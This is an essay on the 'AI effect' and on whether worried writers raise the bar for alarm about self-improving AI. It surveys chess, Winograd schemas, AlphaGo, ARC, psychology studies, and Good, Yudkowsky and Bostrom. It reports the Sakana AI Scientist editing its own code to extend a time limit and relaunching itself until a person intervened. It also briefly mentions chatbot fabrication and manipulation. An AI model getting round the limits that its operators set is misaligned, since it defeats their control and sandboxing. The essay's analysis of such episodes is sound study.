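# The AI effect and the rising bar for alarm about self-improving AI

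## The two moves and how to judge them

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. People saw good chess as a sign of thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat the human champion in 1997, and afterwards they said the machine had only searched very fast. Some writers who fear that AI will start to improve AI, and that the process will escape human control, have made a move that looks similar. AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies, and these writers place the danger later, when AI does all the work of AI research. That may be a sensible correction of a clumsy early guess, or it may be an excuse.

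In September 2024, Scott Alexander, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, described both moves in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He begins with tests of intelligence. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine able to pass for human in conversation could think, and later writers proposed chess, the reading of ambiguous pronouns, poetry or new mathematical proofs. Machines passed these tests, or came close enough that nobody cared about the rest, and each time people decided that the test had been a bad one. Alexander grants that the passes were not clear-cut. His example from mathematics was AlphaGeometry, a program whose proofs covered one narrow kind of problem and interested hardly anyone. That reservation is now out of date, because AI has since solved some important open problems on its own, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues note in *AI Finds A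 Way* (2026).

Alexander offers three explanations for why people keep discarding the tests. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to mimic; the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did it with a few simple tricks. Human pride may be so fragile that people will always refuse to call a machine intelligent. Or intelligence may always be made of parts that do not look intelligent, such as search, statistics and pattern matching, so that anything we understand well enough stops impressing us. He endorses all three, but leans most toward the third.

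These explanations lead to different verdicts. People were right to discard the tests if mimicry is easy, but wrong if they did so out of wounded pride. If intelligence always consists of dull parts, finding dull parts in a machine doesn't show whether it is intelligent, since a single brain cell is dull too. Alexander also notices that each advance seems like a trick on its own, while the whole series makes it look as if people keep raising the standard for intelligence.

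He then turns from intelligence to danger, and concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". In 2010, he writes, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. Among other things, it would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things that its creators neither programmed nor wanted, and edit its own code to gain power. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these in some form. Chatbots made things up, and people called this hallucinating rather than lying. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a New York Times reporter and tried to break up the reporter's marriage, and people treated it as funny or as a software bug. Alexander imagines a future in which "everyone knows" that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet, and people consider this a cybersecurity problem as ordinary as Excel turning things into dates.

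He does not call this a mistake. Nobody should have declared the problem of intelligence solved because ELIZA "treated" a patient, and nobody should fear GPT-4 because it invents journal references. But it bothers him that the habit makes it very hard to draw a line in advance and keep to it.

The argument has two gaps. Alexander names nobody who set these conditions in 2010. He writes that "everyone" regarded an AI editing its own code as a sign of the end, but he gives no quotation. The standard also shifts partway through. His list from 2010 consists of behaviours, but he explains why they no longer frighten anyone by appealing to the absence of malice, which was never on the list.

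### The Sakana episode

The case that prompted the essay involved The AI Scientist, a program that the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in August 2024 with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. A user gives the program some working machine-learning code. The program then proposes ideas, edits the code to test them, runs the experiments, plots the results and writes a paper, at a cost of about $15. A second automated system reviews the paper. The program uses existing language models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet for all of this.

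In some runs, when experiments took longer than the researchers allowed, the program edited its code to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that relaunched the program, and the copies piled up until a person had to step in. Sakana AI's announcement put both incidents under the heading "Bloopers". The technical paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), treated them as a safety problem and recommended that users run the program in a strict sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which it cannot affect the rest of the computer.

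Alexander slightly exaggerates the story when he says the program removed its time limit. The code change reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, two of whom (Cong Lu and Jeff Clune) helped build the system, raised the limit from two hours to four. Accounts also differ on how well the researchers had contained the program. The 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing", while the system's developers, recalling the episode for the 2026 collection, describe a "controlled sandbox".

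Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had looked into this in depth, had a mundane explanation. The AI Scientist edits code through a tool called Aider, which sends a language model the error message with a request to fix it. In this case the error was a timeout, and extending the time limit is an obvious fix. Neither the company's announcement nor the later account mentions any instruction to leave the limit alone.

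Koppel's explanation is a good reason not to read ambition into the episode, but a weaker reason for comfort. A program that treats a limit as one more error to repair would presumably do the same to a limit that mattered. The developers make roughly this point when they say that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at present, but that a more devious agent might be harder to oversee. The episode is still very weak evidence of self-improvement, because the edit gave one experiment two more hours and did not change the capabilities of the underlying language models.

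In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, count the same episode among the warning signs that the world ignored. They concede that the incident was small and the AI weak. In their account of the dismissal, which differs from Alexander's, the most easily alarmed person raises the alarm first, about a system too weak to justify it, and other people rightly dismiss it. After that, nobody can easily raise the issue again, even when the technology has improved. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. On this view, the first dismissal is sound and the mistake is to reuse it, which suggests checking in any later case whether the original reason still applies. Koppel's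 reason was about an error-fixing loop in one tool in 2024, and it does not automatically apply to other systems.

Alexander also predicted that in a few years a program like Sakana's would get a paper past a real journal's threshold and nobody would be convinced of anything. This has partly come true, since a later version cleared a lower threshold in less than a year. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team sent three machine-written papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned.

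This result is easy to play down, and Lu and colleagues report most of the reasons for doing so. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, people had picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the papers was good enough for the main conference. These points are all true, but whether someone is raising them honestly or as an excuse depends on what that person had said beforehand would count.

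### Terms

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. For example, a model finds a better way to train models, and the model trained that way finds an even better one. The term can mean narrowly that one system rewrites itself, or broadly that AI builds its successors. News reports tend to mix the two senses. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), for instance, refers to successors in its headline but defines the term as a process in which AI systems "build, test and improve themselves".

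An *alarm bar* is a condition that someone has said should cause serious concern about self-improvement once AI meets it. An example is "Worry when an AI can design a better AI with no human help." It is unfair to hold one writer to a bar set by another writer or a film. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes close to stating a bar in *When AI builds itself*, the post Axios was reporting on. The post connects the risk of losing control to "full" recursive self-improvement, and the word "full" is important because it means that systems can build their own successors entirely.

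An alarm bar describes a state of affairs that should worry us, and leaves open what anyone ought to do about it. This makes it different from a red line, a phrase that people often use alongside it and that has two meanings. In the discussion under *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 forum post about red lines that AI has already crossed, one commenter used the phrase for something that people must not do, such as releasing a model that violates a safety specification, while others used it for an event that must not happen.

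A *proxy* is an observable milestone that people use as a sign of something harder to observe. For example, the share of a company's code that AI writes is a proxy for how far AI has taken over the company's research. It could be a poor proxy, because a company could come close to 100% while people still make every important decision. That would be *AI-assisted coding*, in which AI writes the code while people choose the goals and judge the results. Under *full automation of AI research*, AI does all the work of developing better AI, including choosing what to try.

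*Motivated reasoning* is judging evidence by a standard that depends on the conclusion one wants. A scientist who rechecks only the results that disappoint her is doing this, even if every recheck finds a mistake.

### What "moving the goalposts" can mean

The accusation covers at least three different acts, and only one of them is clearly a fault.

Someone may change a definition. For example, a writer who once used "self-improvement" for a program that rewrites its own code might now use it for AI that trains a successor. This is fine if the writer announces the change and everyone still judges the old claim by the old meaning. It becomes a problem when the change is unannounced and makes a past statement look better or worse than it was.

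Someone may replace a milestone because it was a bad proxy. They still care about the same thing, but a machine reached the milestone without having it. Chess is the usual example. When brute-force search won at chess, people who wanted to know whether machines could think in general learned that chess was a poor test. Such a correction is more convincing if it comes with a new milestone, stated before the next result is known. Otherwise, it is hard to distinguish from a refusal to accept any milestone.

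The other move is to refuse to concede that a machine has reached a fair milestone. It seldom looks like a refusal, because people phrase it as a correction. When language models solved the pronoun test, some scientists suggested that the answers had leaked into the training data. Alexander allows that they may have been right. The suspicion was reasonable and could be investigated, and it would become a refusal only if someone kept repeating it without caring whether it was true.

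The discussion of red lines shows that the same events can be read in both ways. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* complains that when AI reaches a forbidden capability, people respond by arguing about definitions. A commenter replies that acing benchmarks is very different from posing enough danger to justify a red line. The post describes a refusal to concede, while the commenter describes a bad proxy for danger.

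General suspicion will not settle which description fits. Particular cases can be settled, or at least narrowed, by asking five questions in this order:

1. What did the person originally say, and in what words?
2. Did it happen?
3. What condition, if any, replaced the old one?
4. Do the reasons given for the replacement hold up?
5. What caused the change?

Motive comes last because someone with an incentive to raise a bar may still be right to raise it. Starting with motive would mean explaining an error before anyone has shown that there is one. The first question comes first because critics and defenders both tend to remember the past in their own favor. Alexander's account of the Sakana episode doesn't get past that question. Without a named person and a quotation from 2010, nobody can say whose bar the program met, or whether adding two hours to a time limit would have met it.

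The sceptic who drops chess as a test is protecting an existing belief that machines do not think, while the worried writer who raises the bar for alarm is postponing the confirmation of a belief. On its face, the writer's move looks like restraint, because the writer could have announced that the prediction had come true and the danger had arrived, but chose not to.

Raising the bar can also protect a claim from contrary evidence. If the old claim was that runaway improvement would follow soon after AI began to write AI software, then a world in which AI writes the software and nothing runs away counts against it, and a higher bar lets the writer set that evidence aside. Three founders of the company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), make a charge of this general kind in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to critics who say their work will destroy the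 world. They add that the AI safety community has no single text or standard argument for an opponent to answer. So a raised bar may deny a worried writer credit for a correct prediction or shield the writer from a failed one, depending on what the original claim said would happen next, and how soon.

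## The comparison case: how the AI effect works

Alan Turing described the AI effect in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, before any AI existed. He wrote that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind. When we can explain and predict a machine's behaviour, he thought, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) links this passage to Turing's choice of judges for the test he proposed two years later. He wanted average people rather than experts on machines, and one likely reason is that he expected experts to explain the intelligence away.

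Four later remarks are usually quoted together. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made his around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later wrote that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Pamela McCorduck, in her history *Machines Who Think*, described "a chorus of critics" who said "but that's not thinking" whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers. Rodney Brooks, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, told *Wired* in 2002 that each piece of intelligence stops seeming magical once researchers figure it out, and people call it just a computation. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is supposed to have complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. The evidence for his remark is thin, because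 the usual source is a colleague, Bertrand Meyer, who recalled it after McCarthy died in 2011.

These remarks contain two different complaints. McCarthy's is that AI doesn't get credit for its successes. McCorduck makes the same complaint elsewhere in her book, writing that other fields absorbed AI's successes and left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. A bank that calls its fraud detector "software" fails to credit AI, but it makes no claim about intelligence. Tesler's wording and McCorduck's chorus are about intelligence, and only they describe the AI effect in the sense used here. Hofstadter's slight misquotation of Tesler blurred the two complaints.

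None of the four names a critic who set a test and then withdrew it. Finding such a critic requires looking at particular tests.

### Chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, foresaw this argument in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that people generally believed good chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their idea of thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in 1958, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

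Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, examining about 200 million positions a second. Hofstadter had already given up his prediction that only a generally intelligent program could beat the best players. In 1996, after an earlier version of the machine won a single game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said a player could bypass deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A year later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies.

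Hofstadter's retraction is about as good as a retraction can be. He said what he had believed, accepted the result and publicly changed his mind about chess. The old inference was that anything that plays chess must think, because people need thought to play it, and Deep Blue was a counterexample. McCarthy, who is remembered for saying that AI loses its name when it works, was also unimpressed. He thought this success had taught the field little, and he complained in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had turned into a sport, as if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race.

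The weak point in the sceptics' case is that they objected so late. Shannon's paper had already discussed a machine that would search every line of play to a fixed depth, though he expected it to play slowly and badly. Anyone who thought a win by brute search shouldn't count could have said so during the 47 years between the paper and the win.

### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test and claimed in advance that anything that answered its questions correctly would very probably be doing what we call thinking when people do it. He modelled the questions on an example by Terry Winograd from the early 1970s: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Who feared violence? The answer is the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it changes to the demonstrators. People find this easy,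 apparently because they know how councils and demonstrators behave. Levesque wanted questions that a machine could not answer from grammar or from counting which words tend to occur together.

A 2016 contest offered a prize for scoring 90% on questions where guessing gets nearly half right, and the best entry scored 58%. By 2019 several language models had passed 90% on the standard collection of these questions. That year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting accidental word associations. They wrote about 44,000 new problems, called *WinoGrande*, and used an algorithm to filter out those with such associations. The best model scored 79% on the new problems, and people scored 94%. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 87.5%.

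Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the test, later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan and others. They conceded in the title that the test had been beaten, but they did not think this meant machines had acquired common sense.

This is a better defence than the chess sceptics had. Levesque had ruled out word association before any machine passed, so critics who complain that the models used it are applying an old rule. Sakaguchi and colleagues also made the complaint testable, and it proved partly right. But the defence weakens as scores rise on the filtered problems, because anyone who still attributes the results to giveaways has to find new ones.

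### AlphaGo

Go had a reputation for being hard for computers, though nobody proposed it as a formal test the way Levesque proposed his schemas. A player has roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so Deep Blue's approach would not work. Computer scientists thought a win over a top player was at least ten years off, and people said the game needed something like artistic intuition. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, according to Scientific American. It had learned from human games and from playing against itself, and it combined this learning with search.

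*The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) collects what five critics of AI wrote afterwards. James Bridle grouped go with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles", in contrast to imagination and creativity. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri pointed out that go has fixed rules and a closed setting. Kate Crawford wrote that such programs play millions of games and run statistics on them, and that this "is not magic". Meredith Broussard wrote that AlphaGo was not intelligent because "It has no consciousness". Krašovec concludes that go, once seen as the supreme game of intuition, came to be seen as just a game.

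His evidence doesn't quite support that, because the people who praised go before 2016 are not the people who belittled it later. Krašovec quotes nothing from Bridle, Gray, Suri, Crawford or Broussard before the match, so they may never have thought that go showed much. Opinion among writers on AI can shift without any individual changing their standard, because different writers are speaking up. To show that one of these five changed theirs, Krašovec would need a passage from before the match in which that person treated go as a sign of real intelligence.

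His argument about the reasons is stronger. He notes that Lee Sedol's brain also did nothing but fire neurons in complex patterns, yet no one concludes that Lee wasn't really playing intelligently. Anyone who dismisses AlphaGo's play as "just statistics" has to explain why statistics cannot amount to intelligence.

In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a go program stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It did not play go well in general, but it lured KataGo into a kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged, and a good amateur could learn the trick and win too. This gave the sceptics evidence of a specific gap in what a superhuman player had learned about the game, whereas the critics Krašovec quotes had offered only general descriptions of how such programs work.

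### What psychologists have measured

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, social psychologists then at Stanford, became interested in the subject when they noticed that people discussing AlphaGo kept turning to what AI still couldn't do. Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how researchers drew up a list of 20 human traits. They thought people share ten of these with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things, recognising faces and doing computations. They considered the other ten distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs, feeling love and having relationships. To check the sorting, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared traits and by a lot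 on the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read one of two articles. Half read about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Three further studies tested rival explanations and how little it took to produce the effect. One tested whether the effect arose merely because readers imagined a non-human thing as human-like. Another tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to see and gone along with it. That study addressed only whether guessing explained all of the effect, so guessing may still have contributed. In the last study, just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. Monin told Simmons that the result was the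 same every time.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared traits, but people considered logic and language just as essential to being human after reading the article about AI as after reading the one about trees. Santoro and Monin repeat this finding in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, and add that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

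This missing result weakens the case for citing the paper as proof of the AI effect. McCorduck's critics demote an ability because a machine has acquired it. Santoro and Monin looked for this pattern and found only that people gave more importance to other traits. They also measured beliefs about human nature, not judgments of machines. A participant could decide that love is central to being human and still think that AI is highly intelligent. And because the experiment compared two groups, it did not show any individual setting a standard and then changing it.

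Prompted by a human go champion's defeat, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) studied whether people make up for such a loss by valuing other human attributes more, in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*. They too found no change in how important people considered the threatened abilities, according to *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a 2025 paper that did report a drop in their importance.

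That paper describes three experiments with 920 participants, all Chinese. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had achieved remarkable "agency", meaning the capacity to think and act. A second group read that robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, were still primitive, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.65 in the group that read about capable robots, 5.01 in the group that read nothing and 5.20 in the group that read about primitive robots. The first average was 0.46 and 0.59 standard deviations below the other two, a moderate effect. In the later experiments, ratings of abilities to do with feeling didn't differ between groups, and a sense that the line between people and machines was blurring accounted for part of the effect. When the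 researchers induced that sense directly, it had a small effect on the ratings.

The results may differ from Santoro and Monin's because of the traits tested. Sensing temperatures and doing computations were never very special to humans, so they had little importance to lose. But the scale is a problem because it ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". Someone who has just read that robots are good at planning might move towards the robot end because planning now seems important for robots, without thinking it any less important for people. On average, all three groups also still placed these abilities nearer the human end of the scale.

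Other results point in the opposite direction. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, the participants considered both thinking and feeling less uniquely human, and rated their own abilities higher. This suggests that people don't always fall back on feeling as the trait that sets humans apart. *AI-induced dehumanization* similarly found that machines with social and emotional skills can lead people to see human employees as less human.

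Experiments on art come closer to showing how people judge what machines do. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less when its label said that an AI had made it, and the drop was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Readers also rate creative writing lower once they learn that AI was involved. Raj, one of the researchers behind that finding, told PsyPost in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the reaction had lasted through about two years of data. Since the work is identical and only the label changes, quality can't explain the difference. *Moving the Goal Posts* examined the criteria people use, and found that those who had first judged an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they then judged a human-made one. Their standards did shift, but the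 shift affected how they judged a person's work, and art has no agreed test to pass.

### Why people might do it

Krašovec's explanation begins with how people experience their own minds. We have no access to the processes in our brains that produce intelligent behaviour. We do notice that we are aware, so intelligence and self-awareness seem to be the same thing. He takes this from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who thinks awareness is a simplified model that the brain builds of its own attention.

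People also attribute awareness to almost anything, including puppets and cartoon characters. This is harmless as long as they know that the puppet isn't really aware. The chatbot ELIZA was harmless in the same way, because it had no intelligence that might make people really believe it was aware. When a machine does behave intelligently, people feel that it must be aware if it is intelligent, yet they are sure that it isn't aware. They resolve this conflict by denying that it is intelligent.

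Krašovec calls this a non sequitur, but the reasoning is valid if intelligence requires awareness. He rejects that premise and defines intelligence as the ability to sense the environment and make autonomous decisions that suit it. AlphaGo meets this definition without any awareness. However, he draws the definition partly from an essay about AlphaGo's successor, so somebody framed it with the winning machine in mind. Redefining intelligence after the match so that AlphaGo qualifies is hardly less suspect than what critics do when they redefine it to keep AlphaGo out.

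Krašovec's account also fits only part of his evidence. Of the critics he quotes on AlphaGo, only Broussard appeals to consciousness. The others object that go is narrow, that its rules are fixed or that the program relied on an enormous number of games, and someone could make any of these objections without thinking about awareness. He also says that denials were relatively rare while AI was weak and became common as it improved, which is doubtful because McCorduck describes critics already complaining about checkers programs. His account is a reading of texts, with no survey or experiment to support it. If he is right, people who separate intelligence from awareness should be more willing to call a machine intelligent, and a questionnaire could test that.

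*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) offers a less dramatic explanation. People call someone intelligent for doing something exceptional, and machines change what counts as exceptional. Once everybody had a calculator, perfect arithmetic stopped being impressive and became less common in intelligence tests. Search engines may be doing the same to encyclopedic knowledge. This can happen without anyone feeling threatened or being confused about consciousness. The explanation shows why we stop admiring an ability in *people*, but it gives no reason to deny that a machine needed intelligence to acquire that ability.

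### When the sceptics are right

Sometimes a test really was poor, and people could discover this only when a machine passed it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) allows that revised tests may reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is. But it is hard to explain what was wrong with the old test without giving an ad hoc reason.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, offered a general answer in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. In his formula, roughly, a system scores higher when the new task differs more from what it has met before, and lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needed. A developer with unlimited data can therefore train a system to almost any level of skill at one task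 without making it more intelligent.

This turns Crawford's remark about AlphaGo into an argument. A person who played ten games of go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. A program that needs millions has learned much less from each game, however strong it becomes. A defender of the program can reply that human brains had a head start, since they evolved over hundreds of millions of years through what *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* calls a brute force approach. Chollet proposes counting such built-in knowledge explicitly and designing tests that need only the basic kind all people have, such as a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry.

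He published a test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a real breakthrough, but said that passing ARC did not amount to human-level general intelligence and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

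A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Ordinary people could solve its puzzles, but the leading models scored only a few percent. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. By then, Chollet and his colleagues had previewed a third version, a set of small interactive games without instructions.

This resembles the familiar pattern in which a machine passes a test and the examiner writes a new one, but Chollet has several points in his favour. His 2019 paper listed weaknesses of ARC before any machine did well on it, including that nobody had established whether it measured what it was supposed to. Each new version came with published puzzles and scores, so others could see the standard and try to meet it. He also set an end point for the series in 2024, when he said that general intelligence will have arrived once it becomes impossible to devise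 tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is close to Tesler's joke, except that Chollet means it as a condition that machines can meet.

The argument about computation is the weaker part of his case. Much of the reservation about o3's higher score concerned how much computation it took, but the 2019 formula counts knowledge and experience and leaves computation out. There are good reasons to care about computation, but a sceptic who relies on it against o3 is applying a different standard from the definition that justified the test.

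### The AI effect at its worst

The clearest warning sign is a criterion that someone names only after a machine has passed the test. Levesque excluded word association in 2011, so Sakaguchi and colleagues could fairly appeal to that exclusion in 2019. But nobody had said before AlphaGo won that a go player must be conscious, as Broussard required, and a longer match or a harder game would not have tested for consciousness.

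A reason that would disqualify every possible machine is worse still. "It's just computation" is true of anything a computer will ever do, so a person could say it before seeing the result. The Winograd sceptics' complaint, by contrast, would have failed if the models had scored just as well on the filtered problems.

It is also a bad sign when the critic neither admits that the old test ever carried weight nor proposes a new one. Hofstadter, by contrast, admitted that chess had carried weight as a test, and Chollet keeps publishing new tests.

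## Finding what was originally said about self-improving AI

To show that someone has moved their bar for alarm, a critic needs an earlier and a later statement by that person. The earlier statement needs a date and a condition clear enough that a reader can tell whether AI has met it. The obvious places to look for one are the writings of I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because much later writing about self-improving AI builds on theirs.

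### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

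An AI that writes code under human direction doesn't meet this condition, however good the code is. It would have to outdo the cleverest people at every intellectual task, including deciding what to build.

Good explains what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but he doesn't claim that a lesser machine could never start the same process. So nobody can fairly cite him as a reason to stay calm until an ultraintelligent one exists.

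Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set a lower and much vaguer condition in 1966. He wrote that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once people devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". A critic could argue that today's AI has this capacity, a defender could reply that it isn't genuine, and Minsky's sentence would not settle the argument.

### Yudkowsky up to 2008

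In 1996 Yudkowsky pointed out that computing power was doubling every eighteen months and asked "what happens when computers are doing the research?" His question describes recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. By 2008 he found the line "horrifyingly naive", but he still thought it was right that the future would contain a feedback loop the past had lacked.

In between, he had turned to an idea called seed AI. Soares and Bensinger, who both worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain the reasoning in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean program and leave it to do the hard work of improving itself. Steve Omohundro,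 another early writer on the subject, set a similarly high standard in his talk *Self-Improving AI* (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), which defined a self-improving system as one that understands its own behaviour "at a very deep level".

Yudkowsky made his fullest statement in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2008), during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagines asking a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. The AI applies what it knows and writes one, much as a human programmer would, and nothing recursive has happened. He then imagines asking it for a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one it uses. The AI can install this improvement in itself and use its better memory on every later problem, including improving itself again.

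Yudkowsky had considered AI that writes software on request, and had set it aside, long before such AI was much use. He also did not think it was enough for an AI to edit its own code. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can optimise itself once, run perhaps 50% faster and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled.

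Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size, the total gain is 1/(1 − *k*) times the original as long as *k* is below 1. When *k* is 0.5, for example, the total never exceeds twice the original gain. Once *k* passes 1, each round is bigger than the last and the total has no limit. In a reactor, the reaction dies out at 0.9994 new neutrons for each old one and grows at 1.0006. Yudkowsky used *k* only as a metaphor and doubted that anyone could calculate it for an AI. But he expected self-improvement either to fizzle or to explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

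A day later, in a post called *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that he expected "the real FOOM" once an AI could "do AI theory" as human researchers do. FOOM was his word for a jump within weeks or hours to something far smarter than anything else around. He suggested that the AI should be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, since rewriting its own source code would not be enough.

This is close to the bar that some worried writers use now, which is full automation of AI research. But Yudkowsky's condition is about what an AI can do, while full automation is about who does the work. A company could have an AI that does AI theory brilliantly and still have people choose every project. That AI would meet Yudkowsky's 2008 condition but not the current one.

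He also wrote that the cascade might begin earlier, "at a more primitive level". The next day he described the major nightmare scenario as a mind that is less clever than its programmers but much faster, and whose *k* rises above 1. A coding AI might conceivably fit that description, but only if its improvements multiplied.

The posts also list things that should not happen if he was right. One was that programmers would push an AI that barely modifies itself to the level of a very smart human and then somewhat beyond, without the AI gaining insight into its own workings and without an intelligence explosion. He also thought researchers were unlikely to get an AI even to average human ability without it being able to handle self-modification, and said that if they did, it would count against him "to some degree". Raising the bar could protect these predictions from counterevidence.

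Soares and Bensinger describe a change of mind at MIRI in the opposite direction. They write that the big update of the previous decade was that people might stumble into building very powerful AI before it had improved itself much, and that such an AI could kill everyone without redesigning itself. They also say that the old talk of self-improvement was mainly meant to persuade sceptics that AI could far exceed humans. A reader objected that this revises the history, since MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI. The reader cited the institute's website from about 2006, which is better evidence of its intentions than a recollection from 2022.

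### Bostrom's crossover

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pairs his condition with a simple formula: the speed at which a system becomes more intelligent equals the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes his definition of the "crossover", the point after which improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by other people's work on it. From then on, a smarter system puts more effort into improving itself, which makes it smarter again.

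Whether AI-assisted coding meets this condition depends on how one measures "mainly". A company whose AI writes 90% of its software is well past the crossover if one counts lines of code, but it may not be close if one counts the decisions that make the next model better. Bostrom seems to have meant something closer to the second measure, since he contrasts the system's own actions with work that others do on it, which includes telling an AI what to write. He also expected the crossover to come after AI had reached human level.

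The reading-group post shows how weak a feedback loop can be before the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, so Google is improving itself, but by too little for anyone to notice.

Bostrom's crossover requires AI to contribute most of the improvement, not all of it. Someone who accepted the crossover as the bar for alarm in 2014 and now waits for AI to do every part of the research has raised the bar and should explain why.

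Neither he nor Yudkowsky thought people should wait to worry until these demanding conditions for an explosion were met. Both were already worried when they wrote the founding texts, though no such AI existed, and they wanted people to prepare well in advance.

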